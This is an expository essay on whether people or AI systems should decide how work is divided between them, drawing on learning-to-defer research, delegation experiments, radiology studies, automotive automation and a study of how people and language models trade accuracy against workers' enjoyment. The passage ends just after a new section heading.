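# Should AI Systems or Humans Decide the Division of Labor Between Them?

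## Who can decide who does what

When people and AI systems share work, someone or something has to decide whether a person, an AI system or both will do each piece. Allocation means making that decision, and the allocator is whoever or whatever makes it. For example, an insurance company can let software settle its claims, leave them to human adjusters, or split them between the two.

Engineers have argued about how to divide work between people and machines since the early 1950s, at first in air traffic control and later in cockpits and power plants. A designer usually divided the work once, by type of task, before anyone switched the system on. Present-day AI systems can often do a whole task, but well on some cases and badly on others, so it is more useful to divide the work case by case. The software can also make that division itself. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and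 Osindero, 2026) counts delegation from an AI system to a person among the basic forms of delegation, and points to ride-hailing and logistics firms, where software already assigns and sequences jobs for human workers.

### Four decisions under one word

"Allocation" hides at least four decisions, and a person can hold one of them while a machine holds another.

The broadest decision is about permission, or which tasks an AI system may do at all. A legislature, a regulator or a company's board usually makes it. They might, for example, allow software to pay a claim for a cracked windshield but not to refuse a disability claim. An AI agent (a system that pursues a goal over many steps) takes over part of this decision when it receives a broad objective and chooses which subtasks to do itself and which to pass to other agents or to people. Tomašev and colleagues note that giving an agent the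 most freedom to make these choices would require people to trust it with moral decisions, which they may never choose to do.

The allocation policy, which must stay within those limits, is a general rule, fixed in advance, about which kinds of case go to whom. The insurer's managers might write that every claim above $20,000 goes to an adjuster. Many policies use a threshold, a score at which a case goes to a different reader or gets more readers. For example, the adjuster might see every claim on which the software's confidence falls below 80%. People can pick that number, or software can fit it to past results. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) chose to use the human answer when confidence was low, and set the threshold with a fitting procedure.

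Routing means allocating work case by case, and software usually does it. The insurer's AI scores each claim as it arrives, then either settles it or refers it to a person. A person can also do the routing. In that case, an adjuster opens each claim and either works on it or hands it to the AI. The drawback is that the adjuster has to look at every claim, including those handed to the AI.

The last right is override, which means reversing what another person or a machine has decided. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003), a handbook chapter on how people and machines share control, discusses override by pilots and by aircraft systems. When an airliner's collision-avoidance system tells the pilots to climb or descend, they may disregard the instruction if they are sure it is wrong. In 1995, a Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia, after its pilots pulled up in response to a ground warning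 with the speed brake still extended. Inagaki argues that a mechanism to retract the brake automatically, in effect overriding the pilots' earlier command, could have prevented the crash.

A party can hold one of these rights on paper and still have little influence. Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, separate the party that performs an activity from the party with authority over it, and they treat reassigning work as another action that requires authority. They also separate formal authority from real influence, since whoever chooses which evidence and options reach the decision-maker shapes the decision even without the right to approve it. For example, if the adjuster may overturn any claim the software settles but sees only the claims the software refers, the adjuster will overturn very few settlements.

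### A thousand claims

An allocator's choices can raise or lower the number of correct decisions. Suppose an insurance company has 1,000 claims and can later establish the correct outcome of each. The AI alone would get 900 right, and the adjuster alone would get 850.

| | Adjuster right | Adjuster wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 790 | 110 | 900 |
| AI wrong | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

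The adjuster is less accurate than the AI but still gets 60 claims right that the AI gets wrong. This is called complementarity. The two err on different cases, so a good combination can be right more often than either alone. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) counts a combination as successful only if it is right more often than both the person alone and the AI alone, so here it must get more than 900 claims right.

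The ceiling is the accuracy the company would reach if every claim went to a party that gets it right, whenever there is one. Here that is 790 plus 110 plus 60, or 960 correct claims. Shi and colleagues call the 60 claims where the person would correct a machine error the opportunity, and the 110 where the person would replace a correct machine answer with a wrong one the risk. They show that a perfect allocator can improve on the better party's score by at most the smaller of these two numbers.

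How many of the 60 the company gains depends on the allocator's skill. The allocator's choice makes no difference on the 790 claims that both parties get right or the 40 that both get wrong. It matters only on the remaining 170, which only one of them gets right. An allocator that tossed a coin would send half of those to the right party and finish with 875 correct, 25 fewer than the AI would get alone. To beat the AI alone, the allocator has to choose correctly on more than 110 of the 170, or about 65%.

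To decide who should handle a claim, an allocator needs to know something about that particular claim. If it knows only that the AI is right 90% of the time and the human 85%, its best option is to give the AI every claim. Campagner and colleagues cite a proof that rules based only on overall accuracy cannot in general beat both parties.

One way to judge who can decide the division of labor is by metaknowledge, a party's ability to tell which cases it will get right. *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2019) bases a simple delegation rule on it, in which a party keeps a case if it is certain of the answer and otherwise hands it over. Handing over a case that the party would have got wrong cannot lower the joint score, however weak the other party is.

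With perfect metaknowledge, it wouldn't matter who allocates, because either party could reach the ceiling without knowing anything about the other. An AI that recognized its own 100 errors would refer exactly those claims to the adjuster, who would get 60 of them right, bringing the total to 960. An adjuster who recognized their own 150 errors would pass those claims to the AI, which would get 110 right, for the same total.

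When metaknowledge is imperfect, it matters who allocates. Suppose each party catches only half of its own errors and, for each one it catches, also hands over a claim it would have decided correctly. Suppose too that the receiving party does as well on these claims as on others of the same kind. If the AI allocated, it would hand over 100 claims, and about 924 decisions would be correct in total. If the adjuster allocated, they would hand over 150, and the total would be about 900, the same as if the AI had worked alone. The adjuster's metaknowledge is as good as the AI's, but an adjuster who allocates keeps most of the claims and makes more errors on them than the AI makes on the claims it keeps. People who want the adjuster to allocate therefore need the adjuster to have better metaknowledge than the AI, or need a reason other than accuracy.

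Software usually reports how likely it is to be right as a confidence score, and such scores can be good in two senses. Calibration is how closely the stated confidence matches the actual share of correct answers, so nine in ten claims scored at 90% should be right. Discrimination is how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. If the AI scored all 1,000 claims at 90%, its calibration would be perfect, but the scores wouldn't help an allocator tell which claims were more likely to be wrong. If it instead scored every correct claim at 60% and every wrong one at 50%, its calibration would be terrible, but a threshold of 55% would catch all 100 errors. Shi and colleagues found in their tests that better calibration did not necessarily identify more errors. Calibration does matter when an allocator compares the AI's confidence with a person's, because the two need a common scale.

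The invented insurance example is fairly favorable to the AI. Shi and colleagues assembled 3,957 real items from tasks relevant to overseeing AI systems, such as spotting deception or unsafe plans. The AI got 65.3% right and panels of three people got 62.5%. A perfect allocator would have got 78.0%, more than twelve percentage points above the AI alone, compared with a gain of six points in the insurance example.

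*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better. In the insurer example, that would be a result between 850 and 900. The average covers human-AI combinations in general, and allocation is only one way to combine. Campagner and colleagues distinguish delegation, where only one party produces the final judgment, from integration, where both give a judgment and someone or something merges the two. A poor result for integration doesn't necessarily mean that delegation would also do poorly, but it does show that complementary errors don't guarantee a better team.

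### Fitts's list and the levels of automation

The classic starting point is a 1951 report on air traffic control, edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts. Its authors drew up 11 statements about what people and machines do better, which de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reprint in full. Six favored people:

- detecting faint light or sound
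- perceiving patterns
- improvising
- storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant part
- reasoning inductively
- exercising judgment

Five favored machines:

- responding fast and with great force
- doing repetitive work
- storing information briefly and then erasing it
- reasoning deductively
- doing many things at once

Taken literally, the list is a policy of automating what machines do better and leaving the rest to people. Fitts and his co-authors were more careful, writing that nobody could foresee what machines might do in the future and recognizing that costs and the upkeep of human skills could also matter. Several entries on the human side, such as long-term storage, are plainly out of date.

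Critics objected to treating the comparison as fixed. A function that suits a person in the morning may not suit the same person after ten hours or under time pressure, which is why Inagaki says designers must ask "who does what and when". Sidney Dekker and David Woods, two researchers on human error and automation, rejected such comparisons altogether, arguing that a new machine does not just make up for a human weakness but creates new strengths and weaknesses in the people around it. De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a theory of what designers actually do, since performance is the main reason anyone automates. That defense is reasonable, but it explains past allocations and gives little guidance on new ones.

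A second line of work concerned how much of a single decision a machine should make. Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles, introduced a ten-step scale called the levels of automation. In the simplified version that Inagaki reproduces, the person does everything at level 1. At level 4 the computer suggests one action, and at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto the action. At level 7 the computer acts and then informs the person, and at level 10 it acts on its own and ignores the person. The scale is still useful for describing an arrangement, but it doesn't specify who picks the level or whether the level can change during the work.

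Research on that second matter began in the 1970s, when engineers on a US Air Force project found the pilot and computer choosing reasonable but conflicting actions and asked why a task had to belong to only one of them. This work led to adaptive automation, in which the machine shifts work between itself and the person, and adaptable automation, in which the person shifts it. *What to Automate* (2013) gives the example of an adaptable autopilot, whose level of automation the pilot can adjust at any time. An adaptive system needs a trigger, and *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* lists the options: critical events, the operator's performance, the operator's physiology, a model of the operator's thinking, or a combination of these.

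Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, pooled 35 studies and found that shifting work during operation beat a fixed arrangement or manual control. Performance rose by about a third of a standard deviation, and perceived workload fell by about half of one. This is decent evidence for flexible allocation but much weaker evidence about who should control it, because Johnson's criteria allowed both machine-initiated and person-initiated shifts. The direct comparisons she reviews somewhat favor human control. Under high stress, people who controlled the shifts used more active strategies and felt more confident, while automation that stepped in after a person's performance dropped sometimes added to their workload and anxiety. Inagaki recognized early that a computer that decides when control changes hands may violate the principle that the human remains the final authority, and he thought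 only models and experiments could show when that was worth accepting.

### Three positions

The debate has three main positions. The first is that an AI system should look at every case, settle the ones it is likely to get right and refer the others to people. The second is that people should decide which cases to keep and which to hand to the AI. In image-classification experiments by Fügener and colleagues, the first arrangement did better than the second. The third position is that people should set an allocation policy and software should apply it to each case. The policy's thresholds can give more weight to a serious error than to a minor one.

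Supporters of human and machine allocation disagree first on a factual question, namely whether people or machines have better metaknowledge (the ability to judge what they can do well), and whether a machine's metaknowledge holds up on unfamiliar cases. They also disagree about how much weight to give accuracy relative to other concerns. Workers may resist assignments from software, or lose skill because the machine has taken the cases that kept them in practice (deskilling). Someone has to be accountable when a case is handled wrongly, and the law may restrict who or what can allocate work. The hardest disagreement is about whether people who receive only referrals can lose the overview, a working picture of what the whole system is doing, including the cases that never reach them.

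## The case for letting the machine allocate the work

Supporters of machine allocation treat it as a problem of predicting, for each case, whether the human or the machine is more likely to get it right. Software can learn to do that from records of past cases. If it predicts better than people do, supporters argue, it should allocate the work, even when the people it refers cases to are less accurate overall than the machine.

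### When to refer a case

Since the 1950s, researchers have studied systems that can decline to answer. In the usual design, known as rejection learning, the system receives a fixed penalty for passing on a case. If the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.2 for a pass, the system should answer only when it is at least 80% confident. This design ignores how likely the person who takes over is to get the case right.

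Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed an alternative called learning to defer, which takes the human's accuracy into account. Their example is a program that screens for melanoma and does badly on melanomas without pigment. Under rejection learning, it would pass those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at spotting them, patients do better when the program answers even when its confidence is low. On illnesses that the doctor knows well, the program should pass more cases to the doctor, including some where it is fairly confident.

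Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, worked out the best possible rule when all errors count equally:

*Refer case x if P(person right | x) ≥ P(machine right | x).*

Here x is all the information the machine has about the case, and the machine's chance of being right is the probability of its most likely answer. If an insurer's AI has a 70% chance of being right on one claim and the adjuster has a 60% chance, the AI should keep that claim. If the AI has a 92% chance on another claim and the adjuster has a 97% chance, the AI should refer it. A fixed confidence threshold of 80% would send both claims to the wrong party. If the adjuster's time has a cost, the AI should refer a claim only when the adjuster's advantage is at least as large as that cost.

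This rule requires more information than the delegation rule in which a party keeps what it is certain of, because the machine must estimate the person's chances of success as well as its own. It has to do this without seeing everything the person sees. For example, an adjuster might phone a claimant and learn something that isn't in the file. The machine can learn that adjusters do well on claims of that general kind, but not which claims a phone call would settle.

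### Learning the rule from people's answers

To learn such a rule, the software needs each past case, its correct answer, and the answer a person gave. It uses the person's answer only to check whether they were right.

The obvious method is to train one model to do the task and a second to predict when the person will be right, then compare their confidence on each new case. This works with unlimited data and flexible enough models. When data and models are limited, it can be inefficient because the first model is trained to do well on every case, including those the person will handle anyway. Mozannar and Sontag illustrate this with two groups of cases, where the person is perfect on the larger group. A simple model trained on all the cases may do poorly on both groups. If the person handled the larger group, the model would only need to fit the smaller one. In 200 simulated trials of a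 similar kind, their method of training both parts together beat comparing separate confidence scores by about six percentage points on average.

Their method treats referral as one more possible answer. For each claim, the insurer's AI would give scores to "pay", "refuse" and "refer", which add up to 1, and choose the highest. Training adjusts the scores to minimize a penalty:

*penalty = −log(score of the correct answer) − log(score of "refer"),*

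where the second term counts only if the person got that case right. When the person was wrong, the AI gains nothing by referring and simply learns the correct answer. When the person was right, training pulls the AI toward both the correct answer and referral.

Suppose that for one type of claim, "pay" is correct 70% of the time and the adjuster is right 80% of the time. With enough data, the scores settle at about 0.39 for "pay", 0.17 for "refuse" and 0.44 for "refer", so the AI refers the claim to the adjuster. Each score is the relevant probability (0.7, 0.3 or 0.8) divided by their sum, 1.8, so the option with the highest score is always the one the rule recommends. Mozannar and Sontag prove that this holds in general.

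Collecting people's answers is expensive, so they also tested the method with few of them. They trained a model on about 5,000 small photographs with human answers to guess where people would err on 50,000 others that had none. They simulated the person by drawing one answer at random from those of about fifty online workers per picture, and this simulated person was right 95.2% of the time. The joint system reached 96.3%, with the machine settling about half the pictures itself at 99.2% accuracy. Dividing the pictures by comparing separately trained confidence scores gave 95.1%, no better than leaving every picture to the person.

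The early evidence on learning to defer came largely from simulated people. Madras and colleagues could not easily get data on real decisions, so they trained a second program to stand in for the human. One test involved predicting which criminal defendants would reoffend. The simulated human had extra information but was erratic about younger defendants and less accurate overall than the machine. The best combination still beat both, and the machine learned to refer older defendants more often than younger ones. This supports the claim that a weaker party can improve a stronger one. But the simulated human could not get tired or change its habits after learning which cases the machine was sending it, as a real judge might.

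Accurate routing can also be unfair. Mozannar and Sontag tested a system that flagged offensive tweets. The classifier alone wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English about 23 percentage points more often than other tweets. For a simulated reviewer, the gap was 3 points. When software routed tweets between the two by comparing confidence scores, the gap rose to about 45 points. An organization that adopts machine allocation therefore has to check the fairness of the whole system, since checking each part separately could miss this problem.

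*Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) recounts how later researchers extended the method from one expert to several, from categories to numerical predictions, and from a particular expert to a population of experts. All these versions depend on good estimates of who will be right. A later section covers how well current language models can make those estimates.

### Putting people and an AI in the same job

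The evidence that machines allocate better than people begins with four experiments by Fügener and colleagues. They argue that delegation helps when the two parties have complementary knowledge and the one delegating recognizes this and acts on it. They expected people and machines to have complementary knowledge in tasks such as recognizing objects, where people cannot fully explain how they do it. A machine that learns such a task from examples will learn different rules from the ones people use, and so should make different mistakes. This is a reason to expect some complementarity, but it doesn't show how much. For example, people can add at most one percentage point to the accuracy of a machine that is right 99% of the time.

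In Study 1, 449 online workers classified 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects, choosing among ten categories for each. Some worked alone, while others could delegate pictures to an image-recognition AI whose overall accuracy they knew. All earned five cents per correct answer, whether it was their own or the AI's. In the reverse arrangement, the AI referred a picture to a person whenever its confidence fell below 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone.

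| Arrangement | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People who could delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI that could refer to people | 87.0% |
| Ceiling | 89.9% |

The AI gained ten percentage points by referring pictures to people, more than three-quarters of the 12.9 points available. People gained only 2.3 points by delegating, which could be chance, and would have scored higher by giving the AI every picture. The AI's gain did not depend on a skilled partner, since only three of the 146 people paired with it brought the joint score below what the AI achieved alone.

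The AI's rule was cruder than learning to defer because it treated a person as equally likely to be right on every picture. It still worked, and without a lucky choice of threshold, since any threshold from 65% to 81% gave a joint accuracy above 84%. The AI's scores were well calibrated on average, implying about 77 correct answers out of 100 when the AI got exactly 77. But the gain from referral must have come from good discrimination, meaning that the scores tended to be higher on pictures the AI got right than on those it got wrong.

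Study 2 investigated why people delegated so badly. A new group of 453 workers rated their certainty about each picture from 1 to 4. They consistently delegated the pictures they felt less sure about. Their average certainty rose with average accuracy on the 59 easier pictures, which at least 70% of people had classified correctly when working alone, but the two were almost unrelated on the 41 harder ones. Fügener and colleagues conclude that people were willing to use the AI but lacked the metaknowledge to use it well.

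That conclusion is a little too strong. People were right 43% of the time on the pictures they kept and had rated 1, and 87% of the time on those they kept and had rated 4, so their certainty was useful information overall. The analysis of hard pictures also compares averages across people. It shows that people as a group could not tell which of the hard pictures were hardest, but it doesn't directly measure how well each person could tell their own right answers from their wrong ones.

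Some of the AI's lead comes from its higher accuracy rather than its metaknowledge, since the more accurate party has an advantage as allocator, as in the insurance example. If the AI and the workers had been as good at catching their own errors as the two parties in that example, the AI would have reached about 81% as allocator and people about 78%. The real gap was much wider, so most of it probably does come from the AI's better metaknowledge.

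Could people learn to allocate better? Fügener and colleagues tried three remedies:

- **Explaining a rule.** They advised some people in Study 2 to delegate every picture they rated below 4. Delegation rose from 13% to 34% of pictures, but accuracy rose only from 74.8% to 76.7%, which could be chance.
- **Enforcing the rule.** For another group, software automatically delegated every picture rated below 4. Accuracy reached 77.5%, about the same as the AI alone. Some people may have inflated their ratings to keep control of a picture.
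- **Giving feedback.** In Study 3, some people saw their own answer, the AI's answer and the correct answer after every picture. This made no significant difference to accuracy or delegation.

But an hour of feedback on an unfamiliar task is a weak test of training. Fügener and colleagues leave open the possibility that long-term debriefing, like that given to airline pilots, might improve metaknowledge.

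In Study 4, Fügener and colleagues tested the AI on harder material than it had trained on by blurring all the pictures, which cut its accuracy from 77% to 54%. People working alone scored 48%. With a threshold of 50%, referral raised joint accuracy to about 63%, nine points above the AI alone, and joint accuracy was higher than either party's alone at every threshold below 95%. The AI's confidence therefore remained useful even when its accuracy fell sharply. But the pictures were still of the same kinds, so the result gives limited reassurance about types of cases the AI has never seen.

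The main limitation is that nobody in these experiments received work from the AI. The people in the referral group classified all 100 pictures, like the people working alone. Fügener and colleagues calculated the joint scores afterwards, using a person's answer wherever the AI's confidence was low. The 87% figure therefore holds only if people would do just as well when given only the pictures the AI found difficult. They might concentrate harder on a shorter list, or tire of it or resent it. A later experiment by Hemmer and colleagues gave people such a shorter list.

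Fügener and colleagues acknowledge that this arrangement reduces human control, since the AI passes work to people only when it needs help. But they also see an advantage for workers, describing the AI as less like a boss than an assistant who handles routine work and leaves people the interesting problems. Their experiments did not test this, because the people in them worked on the routine pictures too.

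### Radiologists and the problem with sharing a case

Instead of allocating cases, we could show people the machine's answer and let them decide. People who combined that answer properly with what they know would never do worse on average with it than without it. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested this with 227 radiologists and chest X-rays from 324 patients. They varied whether a radiologist saw an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither.

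The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Accuracy here means agreement with the combined judgment of five experienced chest specialists, since many of the conditions have no definitive test. Seeing the AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, but clinical history, which the AI lacked, did help them. The radiologists and the AI therefore each had something to add, but leaving the radiologists to combine the two wasted the opportunity.

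The average combines two opposite effects. The AI's predictions helped when they gave a condition a very low probability, and did harm when they were uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own, and they treated the two as independent, although both came from the same X-ray. For example, a radiologist might see a suspicious shadow, notice that the AI gives the condition a 50% probability, and become more confident, even though the AI's estimate may be based on the same shadow.

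Agarwal and colleagues then calculated the best way to use the AI's prediction to assign each case to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the prediction. They weighed the cost of a radiologist's time, about $10 per patient, against the cost of mistakes. For one common finding, a cloudy area in the lung, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed finding costs less than $100. If a miss is extremely costly, radiologists should take part in about 51% of cases, and in most of those they should not see the AI's prediction. On this evidence, radiologists should mostly work "next to as opposed to with AI".

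This adds to the image experiments because the participants were professionals and the machine kept its advantage when compared with shared decisions. It also strengthens the case for allocation by software, since the AI's prediction alone is enough to choose who reads each case. But someone still has to decide how heavily to weigh a missed finding, and that decision strongly affects how much work people get.

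The result also depends on the mistakes radiologists currently make. If they combined the evidence correctly, the same calculation would give many more cases to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. Individual radiologists also varied widely around the average, and 48% of them improved with AI help. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 replication by Daniel Martin in which people with a more accurate view of their own ability gained more from AI. Metaknowledge may therefore matter when people share cases with AI as well as when they hand them over.

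As in the image experiments, the allocation was calculated afterwards, so no radiologist worked under it. It also dealt with one finding at a time, whereas a real X-ray can show several. Agarwal and colleagues note that people might change their behavior once they know how a system selects their cases, and that the result may not apply to generative AI. In the MASAI trial in breast screening, by contrast, an AI allocated readings for real patients.

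### When there is no time to ask

Sometimes the moment to act would pass before a person could allocate the work. In *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) use such cases to challenge the principle that a human must always have final authority. They ask what a car should do when the vehicle in front brakes suddenly and the driver, perhaps distracted, does not respond. The car can sound a warning, which leaves the decision with the driver, or brake by itself, which transfers authority to the machine for a few seconds.

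A car can be designed to warn the driver of danger or to brake automatically. A warning prevents an accident only if the car recognizes the danger and notices that the driver has not braked, and the driver then responds in time. Automatic braking needs only the first two steps. Suppose the car recognizes 95% of dangerous situations, correctly notices inaction 98% of the time, and drivers respond in time to 80% of warnings. If the car's two checks fail independently, automatic braking prevents about 93% of the accidents (0.95 × 0.98), and a warning about 74% (0.95 × 0.98 × 0.8). Whatever the numbers, a warning can never prevent more accidents than automatic braking, because it also depends on the driver's response.

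False alarms complicate this comparison. The car is equally likely to misread a safe road in both designs, but an unnecessary warning is only annoying, while unnecessary emergency braking could cause a rear-end collision. The car could reduce false alarms by waiting for more evidence, but a later warning leaves the driver less time to respond, which strengthens the case for automatic braking. Whether automatic braking is safer overall depends on how often the car brakes by mistake, especially since most moments on the road are safe.

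The same reasoning applies when a driver is about to change lanes into the path of a faster car. Here the machine would have to block the driver's action by briefly ignoring the steering input. In theory, this prevents more accidents than a warning. But it also prevents safe lane changes when the car misjudges the traffic, and it requires the car to predict the driver's intentions early, which is harder than detecting whether someone has pressed the brake.

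Inagaki and Sheridan make a strong case for transferring authority to the machine in emergencies that last seconds. Their argument has little bearing on an insurance claim, which can wait for an adjuster. Some jobs fall in between, because each decision could wait but there are too many for people to consider individually. For those jobs, the case for machine allocation depends on the machine's accuracy and the cost of people's time.

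They also report driving-simulator experiments by Inagaki and two other colleagues that compared warnings with automatic action. Drivers readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept a car that blocked their lane changes, even though blocking prevented more accidents and the simulated computer never made a mistake. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people may accept a machine that does what they have failed to do, but resist one that stops them from doing what they want. One solution they propose is to make the steering wheel stiffer when a lane change looks dangerous, while still letting the driver turn it.

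## The case for leaving allocation to people

Someone could accept the evidence that machines allocate more accurately and still want people to do it. Allocation is a form of authority, and being right more often does not by itself entitle a person or a machine to direct other people's work. An allocator may also have to weigh accuracy against other goals, such as job satisfaction. And the machines' advantage may not last, because delegating is a skill, and the people who did it badly in experiments had little chance to learn it.

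### Authority should rest with someone who can answer for it

An allocator has power over other people. At an insurer, for example, it determines whether a person reads a claimant's letter and how many claims an adjuster has to handle that week. People affected by a manager's decisions can ask for reasons, object and sometimes get the manager removed. On this argument, allocation should stay with someone who faces those pressures, even if software would allocate more cases correctly.

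Aviation has a well-known version of the argument. *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991), a NASA report on cockpit design, starts from the premise that the pilot is ultimately responsible for a flight's safety. US regulations give the pilot in command almost unlimited authority to meet that responsibility. Billings concludes that the human operator must be in command, which requires an active role, a continuing flow of information, and the ability to monitor the automated systems. Those systems have to be predictable enough for the pilot to notice when they go wrong, and they should monitor the pilot too, since pilots also make mistakes. This approach, called human-centered automation, also appears in the FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of a US design standard, which tells designers to automate to support users and not simply because the technology exists.

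A pilot can be in command and still delegate a great deal. Billings allows the pilot either to fly the aircraft or to manage the people and machines that fly it. Billings also accepts that automation must take over tasks that are too urgent for people, but leaves the management of the whole to the pilot.

Billings also argued that people were more capable than computers. People could reason under uncertainty and cope with failures that no designer had foreseen, while computers could do so only in narrow, well-understood fields. That was a fair description of computers in 1991, but it is much less accurate now. The argument from responsibility holds up better because it doesn't depend on who is more capable. But if the law held an airline or a manufacturer responsible for the flight instead of the pilot, the same reasoning would give them the authority.

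In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, Dekker and Woods (2002) would rather ask how people and machines can get along together than who should do what. "MABA-MABA" stands for "men are better at, machines are better at", a nickname for lists like Fitts's. They object to such lists because automation changes the skills and routines of the people being compared.

Modern routing software also compares abilities, but case by case and with far more data. Jamieson and Skraaning quote a 1985 review in which Price objected that allocation methods needed large amounts of data on human performance that did not exist and probably never would. An insurer with years of adjusters' decisions on file now has such data. But those records don't resolve Dekker and Woods's objection, because they come from adjusters who handled every kind of claim. Once software has sent an adjuster only difficult claims for a year,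 that adjuster may be better or worse than the old records suggest. The software could retrain on newer decisions, but only after the job had changed.

A comparison of accuracy may also favor the machine's way of working. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), an essay on the field that Fitts helped to found, argues that the field's engineers wanted from the beginning to make people perform more reliably, like the machines they were compared with. An adjuster who spends an hour calming a claimant gets no credit for it in a record of correct decisions. Accuracy alone therefore can't settle who should allocate, though none of this shows that people should.

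The best reply to the argument from authority is that a person can answer for an allocation system without making every allocation. An insurer can put a named manager in charge of its routing software. Claimants and adjusters can ask that manager why the software settles small claims by itself, and the insurer can dismiss the manager if the answer is bad. The software's recorded estimates may even be more informative about a single claim than a supervisor who remembers only that it looked simple.

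Billings's conditions are also hard to meet at scale. A pilot commands one aircraft, but a supervisor who spent one minute allocating each of a thousand claims would need almost 17 hours. The supervisor would soon start skimming or following a rule of thumb, and would then no longer really be in command. The argument from authority is therefore strongest when allocations are few and very important, such as deciding whether a surgeon or a robot will perform an operation. For large volumes of routine work, the argument supports having an accountable person in charge of the allocation software, provided that person understands it well enough to give real reasons for what it does.

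### Accuracy is not the only thing that counts

In 1973 the economist Herbert Simon asked whether organizations should give up some efficiency to make work enjoyable. Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues put a version of this question to 800 online workers in the United States (*Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, 2026). Each worker played a manager who assigned special projects to either an AI or an employee. An employee given a project would do it instead of their usual work.

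The manager saw two numbers for each project. One was the employee's expected accuracy minus the AI's, which ranged from −35 to 35 points. The other was how much the employee would enjoy the project compared with their usual work, from −100 (much less) to 100 (much more). Of the 800 participants, 200 saw only these numbers. The other 600 also learned whether the project's importance to the organization was low, medium or high.

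Collins and colleagues described the choices with a standard statistical model:

*P(employee gets the project) = σ(a + b × accuracy difference + c × enjoyment),*

where σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and a captures any general preference for people or AI. Dividing b by c gives an exchange rate, the number of enjoyment points that make up for one lost point of accuracy. Among the 200 participants it was 3.46. An employee who was 10 points less accurate than the AI therefore needed about 35 extra points of enjoyment to have the same chance of getting the project.

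People gave more weight to sparing an employee an unpleasant project than to assigning a pleasant one. The exchange rate was about 3.0 for projects the employee would like less than their usual work, and 4.1 for those they would like more. People were also less willing to give up accuracy as the stakes rose, with a rate of 3.0 at low stakes, 4.0 at medium and 6.1 at high.

Collins and colleagues gave nearly the same instructions to 21 language models. Most of the models also gave up some accuracy for enjoyment, but the amount varied widely. Thirteen differed significantly from people, and eight of those required more enjoyment per point of accuracy than people did, in one case about 25 points. GPT-5 usually chose the more accurate worker and gave enjoyment a little weight. Grok 4.20 mostly chose the employee only when the employee was both more accurate and happy to do the work. Six models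 gave more weight to pleasant projects than to unpleasant ones, the opposite of what people did.

The stakes also affected most models far more than they affected people. From low to high stakes, the exchange rate rose by about 3 points for people and by a median of 18 points for the models. Of the 21 models, 17 gave enjoyment more weight than people did when stakes were low, but 19 gave it less weight than people did when stakes were high. Five models always chose the more accurate worker at high stakes, regardless of how the employee felt.

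Suppose the AI is 10 points more accurate on a project that the employee would enjoy 50 points more than their usual work. Setting aside any general preference for people or AI, the average participant would lean toward the employee at low stakes and toward the AI at high stakes. About 30 points of extra enjoyment are enough to offset the AI's accuracy advantage at low stakes, compared with about 61 at high stakes. Those five models would always give the high-stakes version to the AI.

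A company that lets a language model assign work therefore adopts the weight the model gives to employees' enjoyment, probably without knowing what it is. If the company switches to another model, employees could lose their favorite projects without any manager deciding that they should. Whoever labels projects as high or low stakes also gains a lot of influence, because the label strongly affects how most models assign work. Telling the model what weight to use might reduce these differences, though Collins and colleagues did not test this, and a person would then have made the trade-off.

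The experiment measures what people and models choose, but it doesn't establish which choices are right. Collins and colleagues say they are not recommending any particular balance. A model that always picks the more accurate worker departs from the participants' average, but it may be right to if the project is a cancer diagnosis. The participants also lost nothing by being generous, since no real customer suffered from a less accurate decision. The figure of 3.46 has little meaning outside the experiment because the enjoyment scale is arbitrary, and real managers would seldom know workers' accuracy or enjoyment scores in advance.

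There is a good reply here as well. Software can take account of enjoyment once someone decides how much it is worth. The rule for referring a case from learning to defer could become:

*Refer case x if P(person right | x) + e/346 ≥ P(machine right | x),*

where e is the person's enjoyment on the same scale from −100 to 100, and 346 comes from the exchange rate of 3.46 points of enjoyment per percentage point of accuracy. If an adjuster would enjoy a claim by 50 points more than other work, the software would refer it even when the AI was 14 percentage points more likely to get it right. Written out like this, the trade-off looks less kind, because claimants pay for the adjuster's enjoyment. One percentage point of accuracy on 1,000 claims is ten wrong decisions.

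Other goals are a reason for people to choose the weights in the formula, but they can do that without choosing who takes each case. A human allocator still has one advantage: knowing about things that nobody thought to put in the formula. For example, a supervisor may know that an adjuster's father has just died and avoid assigning that adjuster fatal accident claims for a while, whereas software could do this only if someone entered that information.

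### People could get better at delegating

In the image-classification experiments by Fügener and colleagues, people delegated badly, and neither advice nor feedback helped much. Later work suggests that this human limitation is not fixed.

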